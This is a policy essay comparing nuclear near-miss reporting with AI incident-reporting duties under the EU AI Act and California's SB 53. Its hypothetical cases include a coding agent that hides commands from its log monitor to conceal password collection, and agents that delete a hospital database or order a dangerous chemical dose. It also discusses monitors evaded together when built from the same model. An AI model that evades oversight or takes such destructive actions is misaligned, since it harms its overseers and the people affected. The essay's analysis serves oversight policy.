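The written report must be clear to a reader who understands nuclear plants but doesn't know that particular one. It gives the cause of each failure or error, how staff discovered it, which other equipment could have done the same job, what the company will do to prevent a recurrence, and any similar events the company knows of at the same plant. It also names a person the reader can telephone. An engineer at Three Mile Island could have learned from such a report that another plant's crew had stopped its pumps too soon, and why.

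Reports help only if somebody reads them and acts on them, so in 1979 the NRC set up an office to analyze operating data from all plants and hired Michelson to run it.

Reporting is also a burden, and the NRC has reduced it before. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) reduced or dropped reports on events of little safety significance. In 2018, the industry's trade association asked the agency to abolish all rapid notifications of non-emergency events. In response, the NRC staff's *Proposed Rule* (2024) would have dropped six of these notifications, including the eight-hour notice of a fault that could have prevented a safety function. A staff member formally objected that this would make the agency less open and shift work to its inspectors at each plant. The staff replied that inspections and the 60-day written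 reports would keep the agency sufficiently informed.

The staff put the net benefit at $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule, or only about $40,000 to $50,000 for each American reactor. But the damage to learning might also be small as long as the written reports continue. A telephone call within eight hours helps the NRC respond to an event in progress. Eighteen months passed between the Davis-Besse event and the accident at Three Mile Island, so a good report after 60 days would have been early enough to warn the plant's operators.

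The question is now part of a much larger rewrite of the NRC's rules under a presidential order. The changes that the agency proposed in September include new requirements for reporting nonemergency events (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The final version is due on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The NRC's chairman was asked in a letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), whether the agency has weighed the combined safety effect of 27 simultaneous rulemakings.

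### How close was it?

The NRC uses precursor analysis to pick out the dangerous events from thousands of written reports. The analysis estimates how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. The NRC set up the program in the summer of 1979, following a recommendation made the year before the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

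Suppose that a plant loses its normal cooling. Two independent safeguards remain, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If both fail, the operators fail to prevent core damage one time in 10. The conditional probability of core damage is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. If one of the safeguards was already broken, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability rises to 1 in 1,000, even though the outcome is no worse and an outside observer could not see the difference.

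The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the current thresholds. An event is a precursor at 1 in 1,000,000, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant one at 1 in 1,000. The first version of the example is therefore an ordinary precursor and the second a significant one. The NRC may use a somewhat higher threshold for the lowest class when an event begins with a sudden disturbance, such as a loss of grid power, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

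Many precursors involve no disturbance, only equipment that would have failed if needed. The NRC calculates how much each such fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In 2024 a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, and the NRC lists the fault as lasting 195 days. Suppose that losing such a generator doubles the yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Over 195 days the increase is about 5 in a million, enough to make the fault a precursor. Over two weeks it would be about 0.4 in a million, too small for the fault to count.

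The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the program evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 passed the lowest threshold for accident probability, 26 exceeded 1 in 1,000 and three exceeded 1 in 10. If each of the 262 is assigned the lowest probability in its tenfold band, the three worst account for about 84% of the total. The number of near misses is therefore a rather poor measure of danger. An industry could halve its precursors by fixing small faults and still face almost the same risk of an accident.

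The method's weak point is its assumption that safeguards fail independently. If the same crew serviced both safeguards in the example and made the same mistake on each, the second might fail one time in 10 after the first had failed, and the estimated probability would be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Estimates of how often operators would recover from a failure are also uncertain, because their performance under stress is harder to test than a pump's.

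Both problems would be worse for AI. A developer might put two monitoring programs between an agent and the internet and multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both would fail, but if both are copies of the same model, an action that gets past one may well get past the other. Engineers also have decades of records on how often a diesel generator fails to start, whereas the failure rate of an AI safeguard can change whenever a developer releases a new model. An AI precursor analysis could still rank events roughly by listing which safeguards were left and whether they could fail together, but its probability estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

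### Inspectors from other companies

In December 1979 the power companies themselves founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company that operated a nuclear plant joined. INPO collects event reports, picks out the serious ones and sends the plants recommendations. Its inspection teams later check whether each plant has carried them out. This fills a gap that existed in 1978, when nobody was responsible for making sure that Dunn's advice reached a control room.

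A team visits each plant about every two years. It includes experienced staff from other companies, who spend a couple of weeks watching control room shifts, maintenance and training, and then grade the plant. They are hard to fool because they do the same work at their own plants, and they take what they learn back with them.

INPO can't fine a company or close a plant. Its influence comes partly from embarrassment. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), described annual meetings at which chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. INPO also has financial influence through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the companies, which covers damage to plants and long shutdowns. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Because the companies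 own the insurer, they have a direct reason to care if another company runs its plant badly.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote bluntly to the utility's directors, and its top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have helped remove the management, but only after the regulator had shut the plant.

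INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Secrecy probably helps inspectors, because managers will admit more to a visiting colleague than they would in public. But it also means that people who live near a plant can't find out what the inspectors thought of it, and outsiders have no good way to judge whether INPO is strict enough.

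### After Chernobyl

INPO's inspections covered American plants. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and for two days the Soviet government told other countries nothing. Those countries began to suspect an accident on 28 April, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms.

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, and it took effect a month later. Governments must tell affected countries what happened, when and where. This duty applies only when a release of radioactive material has occurred or is likely, and the release may cross a border and matter for another country's radiation safety. Reporting nuclear weapons accidents is voluntary.

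A notice under the convention protects neighbouring countries from an accident already under way. It would not have covered the earlier near miss whose lessons might have prevented Chernobyl. In 1983, engineers testing a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase its power. As at Babcock & Wilcox, the designers knew of the problem, but they had not corrected the rods by 1986, when inserting them contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

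Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989 to extend INPO's approach to other countries. It sends teams of plant operators from other countries to inspect plants, and its members exchange reports on events. Regulators share reports separately through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. National authorities report significant events, along with their causes and lessons, and only participants can read the full reports.

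The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to explain the severity of events to the public. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level represents an event about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island was rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. The scale also covers near misses, since an event that harms nobody can reach level 3 if it used up most of the plant's safeguards. However, engineers can't learn what to fix from a rating alone.

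None of these arrangements can force an operator to apply a lesson from abroad. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. Other operators could read about the flood, but eleven years later the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan still had emergency generators in basements that a tsunami could flood.

### What the record shows

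The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, because automatic shutdowns are hard to hide and their definition has changed little. More recently, the NRC identified no event at a power plant in fiscal year 2025 serious enough to count as an "abnormal occurrence" in its report to Congress. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the agency's top performance category.

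Counts of precursors are weaker evidence of whether plants have become safer. The NRC counted 149 over the preceding decade in one annual report and 138 in a later report, a difference too small to prove much. Other totals depend on the reporting rules, so when the NRC stops asking for reports on minor events, the number of reports falls even if the plants are no safer.

It is hard to say which institution deserves credit for the improvement at American plants. INPO, the new NRC rules, better control rooms and wider use of training simulators all arrived within a few years of one another and reached practically every plant, so researchers have no similar plants without INPO to use as a comparison. Owners also had a commercial incentive to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and that incentive grew when many states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s. The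 economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that plants sold to independent companies in that period had safety records at least as good as before. Some of the worst performers also closed, which raised the average without improving any plant.

The most serious near miss since then also happened at Davis-Besse. Early in 2001, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found dangerous cracks in the nozzles on top of a reactor vessel. The NRC alerted other plants that August and asked the most vulnerable ones to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner obtained a delay until February 2002. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC classed the plant's faults as a significant precursor, and for years its annual reports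 listed that event as the most recent one.

This time the warning reached Davis-Besse within months, whereas in 1977 and 1978 warnings had not reached other plants that quickly. Correction was still delayed because the owner wanted to keep the plant running and the regulator gave way. The reporting system had improved a great deal, but it could not force either of them to act on the warning.

### Why operators shared, and whether AI developers would

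The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to nuclear companies. The public doesn't distinguish carefully between reactors, so an accident at the worst plant can lead to new rules, lost licenses and protests at even the best plants. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year, and companies that had no part in the accident spent heavily on changes to their own plants.

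Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors must help pay. The maximum is more than $150 million per reactor. A company that withholds a useful warning therefore risks having to help pay for an accident at another company's plant.

Power companies also had little to lose by sharing warnings. In 1979 most American power companies were local monopolies that sold electricity at prices set by the states, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. Suppose a warning would lower the chance of an accident at another company by *d*, such an accident would cost the sender *s*, and sending the warning costs *c*. Sending it is in the sender's interest if *ds* is greater than *c*. For the power companies, *s* was very large and *c* was close to zero.

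AI developers are in a different position on both counts. They compete for the same customers, and a frank account of how an agent escaped may reveal how a company trains or monitors its models, or give a plaintiff evidence. That raises *c*. *s* may even be negative, because if one developer's model wipes a client's records, the client may move to a rival, which then gains from the accident. In that case, a developer has no self-interested reason to send a warning, however small *c* is.

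After a catastrophe, though, governments might restrict every developer's models, and no company could expect to profit from the confusion. So the shared-fate argument is fairly strong for the worst AI accidents but weak for everyday ones. Near misses for the worst accidents may look like everyday faults, as the stuck valve did in 1977, so developers would need to share many seemingly minor events to catch the few serious ones.

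The power companies' history is another reason for caution. In 1977, an accident at one company would already have hurt them all, yet the warning did not get through. They changed course in 1979, after they had seen an accident and the harm it did them. If AI companies follow the same course, they will set up their equivalent of INPO only after a serious accident of their own.

Governments could try to create the incentive earlier. A compulsory insurance pool on the Price-Anderson model would make each developer pay for part of the damage that the others cause, and the insurer could set premiums by how well each company reports and corrects its near misses. No such pool appears to exist for AI. Premiums would be difficult to set because insurers have no long record of AI accidents, and a small developer might not be able to pay its share. Inspections by rivals, which worked for INPO, would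 also be awkward because inspectors could learn a competitor's valuable secrets. Outside specialists could inspect instead, though they would have less experience of running the systems.

AI developers already have a better incentive to share warnings with their customers than with their rivals. Babcock & Wilcox's first duty in 1977 was to the power companies that ran its reactors, and an AI developer has much the same duty to the banks, hospitals and software firms that build on its model. A fault that one customer finds is probably present in the others' products too, so the developer has a commercial interest in warning them. That interest wasn't enough at Babcock & Wilcox, so a developer would be wise to give somebody the authority to send the warning without waiting for another department to agree.

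## What AI developers must report in the EU and in California

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, and California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies still have a great deal of discretion, largely because both laws define most reportable events by the harm they cause, which leaves out most near misses. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

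### The EU's two duties

The AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or control a water supply. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models. A company that sells a recruitment tool built on its own large model could have both duties. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises such companies to align their procedures.

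Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. It would cover harm to a patient whose doctor chose the wrong treatment because a program had misread a scan. But one of the listed results must have happened. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says it wants to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible, yet Article 3(49) has no counterpart to the OECD's "hazard", an event that could have caused harm.

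Under Article 73, the provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it finds that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule is sensible for software because installing an update can destroy the evidence.

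The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", a violation of EU law that has harmed people in several countries or is likely to. This part of Article 73 can therefore apply before a violation causes any harm.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft for consultation that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It is unclear whether a final version exists. The draft expressly leaves out the duty in Article 55(1)(c), so developers of general-purpose models have to look elsewhere for details of that duty.

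### The Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. They must send reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the deadlines. A company that signs it must send a first report within:

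- two days, if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days, for a death
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model played a part in the incident. While the incident continues, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

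Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still obey Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way.

The five-day rule expressly covers cases where someone steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself. Neither event is on the Article 3(49) list, so the Code probably goes further than the Act it interprets. A company that did not sign the Code could argue that it has no duty to report a theft until somebody suffers serious harm.

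The Code also mentions near misses in two places. A report on a serious incident should include any related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses. A near miss can also be a reason for a signatory to revise the risk report it gives the AI Office on a model. The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for these incidents, with fields based on the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, a report should cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause, any safeguards that failed, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. The Commission also clarified that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This may slightly reassure a company's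 lawyers, but a plaintiff who obtained the report could still use the facts in it.

### Which EU duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the regulation's publication to 24 July and its entry into force to three days later. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside other products from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

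Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. It binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that set the legal framework for those systems have been postponed, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A lawyer could still argue that Article 73 itself took effect on its original date, 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules.

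The duty on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, but developers replace their leading models so quickly that this exception matters less each month. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the Omnibus's main changes.

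It is somewhat unclear whether reporting duties cover models that a company has not released. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but signatories to the Code commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. If an unreleased model escaped from a test, a signatory could therefore be obliged to report it under the Code but dispute that the Act required it to.

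### California's critical safety incidents

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury
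- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Companies do not have to report deception that happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Without this exception, they would have to report every safety test that succeeded in provoking deception.

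A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law's reference to such a risk materializing most naturally means harm on that scale. A smaller harm arguably also counts if the danger behind it was large enough, but companies have little reason to read the law that way.

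California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If an agent is out of control and about to injure somebody for the first time, the event does not qualify unless the agent has also deceived its developer. Without such deception, SB 53 would not require the developer to call the police before the injury, though any responsible company would.

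Fifteen days is also far too long for the US–China incident channel, where officials might need to send a warning within hours.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer does not have to explain the cause or what it has changed. Under the codified text published by Counsel Stack, a developer with new information "may" amend its report. An emergency official could respond to such a report, but an engineer at another company would learn little from it, and much less than from the written reports that reactor operators must file.

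### Secret summaries and annual reports

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These summaries are valuable because a company may use a powerful model in its own research long before selling access to it. But the law requires only a summary of the assessment, so the company could leave out near misses that prompted it.

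The summaries are confidential and available only to staff who need them. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state can share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

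Anonymity will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If only three events qualify in a year and one of them shut down a hospital, most readers will be able to guess which company was responsible. If officials remove enough detail to prevent this, they may also remove what other companies could have learned from. Because the triggers are so narrow, the first report could also be nearly empty, and readers might mistake that for a sign that little had gone wrong.

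California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face this fine. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

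The size of the fine may matter less than the chance that a violation is discovered. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Employees who speak up

SB 53 protects an employee who warns of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or who reports a violation of the law. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

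This is probably the widest route by which California could learn of a near miss, because a danger can be specific and substantial even if nobody has been hurt and the company has broken no rule. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Contractors lost their protection altogether, although developers often hire them to test models.

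Other employees can rely on an older California law, which protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation. That law would be less useful after a near miss, since failing to report one usually isn't a violation. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it would also be less useful after a near miss.

### The duties side by side

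| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55(1)(c) and the Code | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | A serious incident or widespread infringement | A serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | One of four kinds of critical safety incident |
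| To whom | The national market surveillance authority | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority if life is in imminent danger |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Contents | Details left to guidance; the provider must also investigate | Events, harm, cause, failed safeguards, response, related near misses | Date, reason the event qualifies, short description, whether use was internal |
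| Updates | An incomplete first report, then a full one | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other sensitive information | The same | Exempt from the public records law |
| Publication | No regular public report of incidents | No regular public report of incidents | Anonymized annual report from 2027 |
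| Maximum penalty | Set mostly by member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Position in December 2026 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-model law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

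The US federal government has issued demands and advice, but there is no comparable federal statute. In October, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents.

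SB 53 could make federal guidance of this kind enforceable. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if its standards are roughly as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standards then violates California law if it doesn't meet them.

### Weights stolen, nobody hurt

Suppose intruders copy a frontier model's weights from a developer's servers. The developer finds out a week later, and as far as anyone knows, the intruders have not yet used the model.

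The developer does not have to report the theft under SB 53, because the theft has not resulted in death or injury. If the thieves use the model three months later to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the developer must report within 15 days of discovering this. That is too late to warn the hospital, or to help American officials who might have wanted to alert other governments when the theft came to light.

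In the EU, a signatory of the Code must report the theft within five days. A company that has not signed could argue that theft is not among the listed harms. The Commission might answer that losing a model worth billions of euros is serious harm to property, though the definition seems meant mainly for harm that AI does to others. Article 73 does not apply because the thieves took a general-purpose model, not a high-risk system.

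### A model that hides from its monitor

In the next case, a coding agent that a company's customers are using works out that a monitoring program reads its logs, and starts leaving some commands out of them. A month later, an engineer discovers that the agent has been hiding that it collected passwords. Nobody has been harmed.

In this case, California's law comes closest to covering a near miss. The agent deceived its developer outside any test designed to make it do so, so the law covers the incident if the agent's conduct demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It probably does if the passwords open the servers that hold the model's weights, but probably not if the agent was only hiding that it had skipped some routine checks. The developer makes this judgment first, and two honest companies might reach different answers.

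Under the EU's definition, the deception alone is not a serious incident, since it led to none of the listed harms. If collecting the passwords counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory of the Code has five days to report it. Otherwise the company may need to revise its risk report on the model, because an agent that can evade monitoring undermines the argument that the model is acceptably safe.

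### A hospital goes offline

A software company builds an administrative agent on another company's general-purpose model and sells it to a hospital. The agent deletes the database that matches patients with appointments and test results. Ambulances go elsewhere for nine hours while technicians restore a backup.

Hospitals can count as critical infrastructure in the EU, but a disruption must be both serious and irreversible to require a report. A nine-hour loss of records is serious, but the technicians reversed it. If all the patients recovered, the model's provider could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the outage. If a patient died because an ambulance had to drive further, the agent would have led to the death at least indirectly, and the provider would have ten days to report it under the Code.

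The provider also has to learn of an incident before it can report it, and it may know only that a customer's software made some requests that day. Under the Code, signatories should look for incidents in sources such as press and police reports, and make it easy for customers and others to notify them. Article 73 might also bind the software company after 2027, depending on what the agent does. A program that decides which emergency patients to treat first is high-risk, while an ordinary scheduling tool probably is not.

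SB 53 would not cover the outage if no one were injured. Even if a patient died, the developer would have to decide whether it had lost control of the model, and the law does not define loss of control. If the hospital had given the agent permission to delete records and the agent deleted the wrong ones, a lawyer could call this an ordinary mistake. The outage would have to do far more damage to count as a catastrophic risk that had materialized.

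### A command that never reached the pump

In the last case, an agent that controls a town's water treatment instructs a pump to add a hundred times the normal dose of a chemical. A mechanical limit on the pump prevents this. An operator sees the alarm and disconnects the agent.

Neither SB 53 nor Article 55(1)(c) requires a report, because nobody was hurt, the water supply was not disrupted and the agent did not deceive anyone. Neither duty depends on whether five safeguards remained or only the mechanical limit, although an engineer would consider that the most important fact about the event.

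The EU has a rule for a case like this, but the Omnibus postponed it until December 2027. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. A program that acts as a safety component in a water supply is high-risk, so its provider may then have to report the blocked command even though the event would not count as a serious incident. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model would have no equivalent duty, although other plants may be running agents built on the same model.

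In California the company could report the event voluntarily, with a small risk that the report would become public. The public records law exempts reports of critical safety incidents, but a report of a less serious event might not qualify. The company would then need another exemption to apply, such as the one for trade secrets.

### The argument for narrow triggers

Legislators deliberately kept SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident narrow. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including theft of model weights and serious safeguard failures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that legislators then narrowed the new bill further in response to opponents. They limited some kinds of critical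 safety incident to events that actually cause harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

Supporters of narrow triggers worry most that officials will receive too many reports. The Office of Emergency Services also handles wildfires and earthquakes, and a large developer's monitors may block thousands of suspicious actions a day. Suppose a broad rule brings in 5,000 reports a year, ten of which reveal a serious danger, and officials have time to investigate 100. If they choose at random, they will find one of the serious reports about every five years. If a narrow rule brings in only 50 reports a year, including two of the ten serious ones, officials can investigate them all and find both.

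Officials don't have to pick reports at random. If a quick first reading keeps nine of the ten important reports and 1% of the rest, they are left with about 59 reports, nine of them important. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that how broad a reporting trigger should be depends on how well an office can sort the reports it receives. California could start with a fairly narrow rule and widen it as its staff gain experience. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the sorting of incident information among the choices that will shape California's system for years.

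Liability is a harder problem. An engineer's report that a safeguard nearly failed may become evidence in a lawsuit, and a broad reporting duty could lead companies to write down as little as possible. The Commission's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing offers limited protection. Pilots in the United States are better protected. NASA, which cannot punish them, collects their reports and removes their names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids a penalty.

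A similar rule for AI could keep near-miss reports out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to anyone who sues. Companies would risk less by reporting candidly, and victims would keep most of their evidence. The rule should not cover deliberate violations, or a company could report its own misconduct to get immunity.

The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but it applies more to how reports are handled than to which incidents must be reported. A regulator can know that an agent escaped through a particular kind of flaw without learning how the company trained it. SB 53 already makes reports confidential and requires the state to consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. But other developers cannot repair a fault they have not heard of, so officials could send every developer a short technical warning that leaves out the source.

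### Waiting for harm

The main objection to harm-based triggers is that they work against the law's purpose. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as meant to give policymakers evidence about AI risks early enough to use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which the law drew, called this approach "trust but verify". But if a company has to report a loss of control only after someone is injured, the state receives the evidence after it would have been most useful. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

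Harm-based rules also depend on what a company notices. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents carefully will have more to report than one that does not. According to *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI proposed a remedy in August, asking California to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links this change of position to the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which state officials said fell below the reporting threshold.

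Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower one (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom has since moved towards Wiener's position. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, he asked officials to consider extending the definition of a critical safety incident to a range of loss-of-control incidents. In November the state recommended expanded incident reporting and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The legal definition of a critical safety incident has not changed.

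Widening the definition would still leave out most AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should extend to smaller open models and the agents built on them. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A law that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would not cover such a worm, and a worm running on thousands of private computers may have no obvious developer to report it. Victims and security researchers would have to report it instead. California lets the public report critical safety incidents but doesn't require officials to review these reports.

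A better reporting trigger for frontier models would rest on facts that an engineer can check quickly. The rules could require developers to report whenever an agent acts outside its permitted environment, somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or only one safeguard prevents an action that would have caused a listed harm. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would not have to report blocked actions that several other safeguards could still have stopped. They could report less urgent events every three months, with the summaries of internal risk that large developers already have to send.

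Developers would still argue about borderline cases, such as whether two monitors built from the same model count as one safeguard or two. Regulators would need to settle that question in advance, because a developer that has just had a near miss has a strong incentive to count them as two.

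## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and who learned from them

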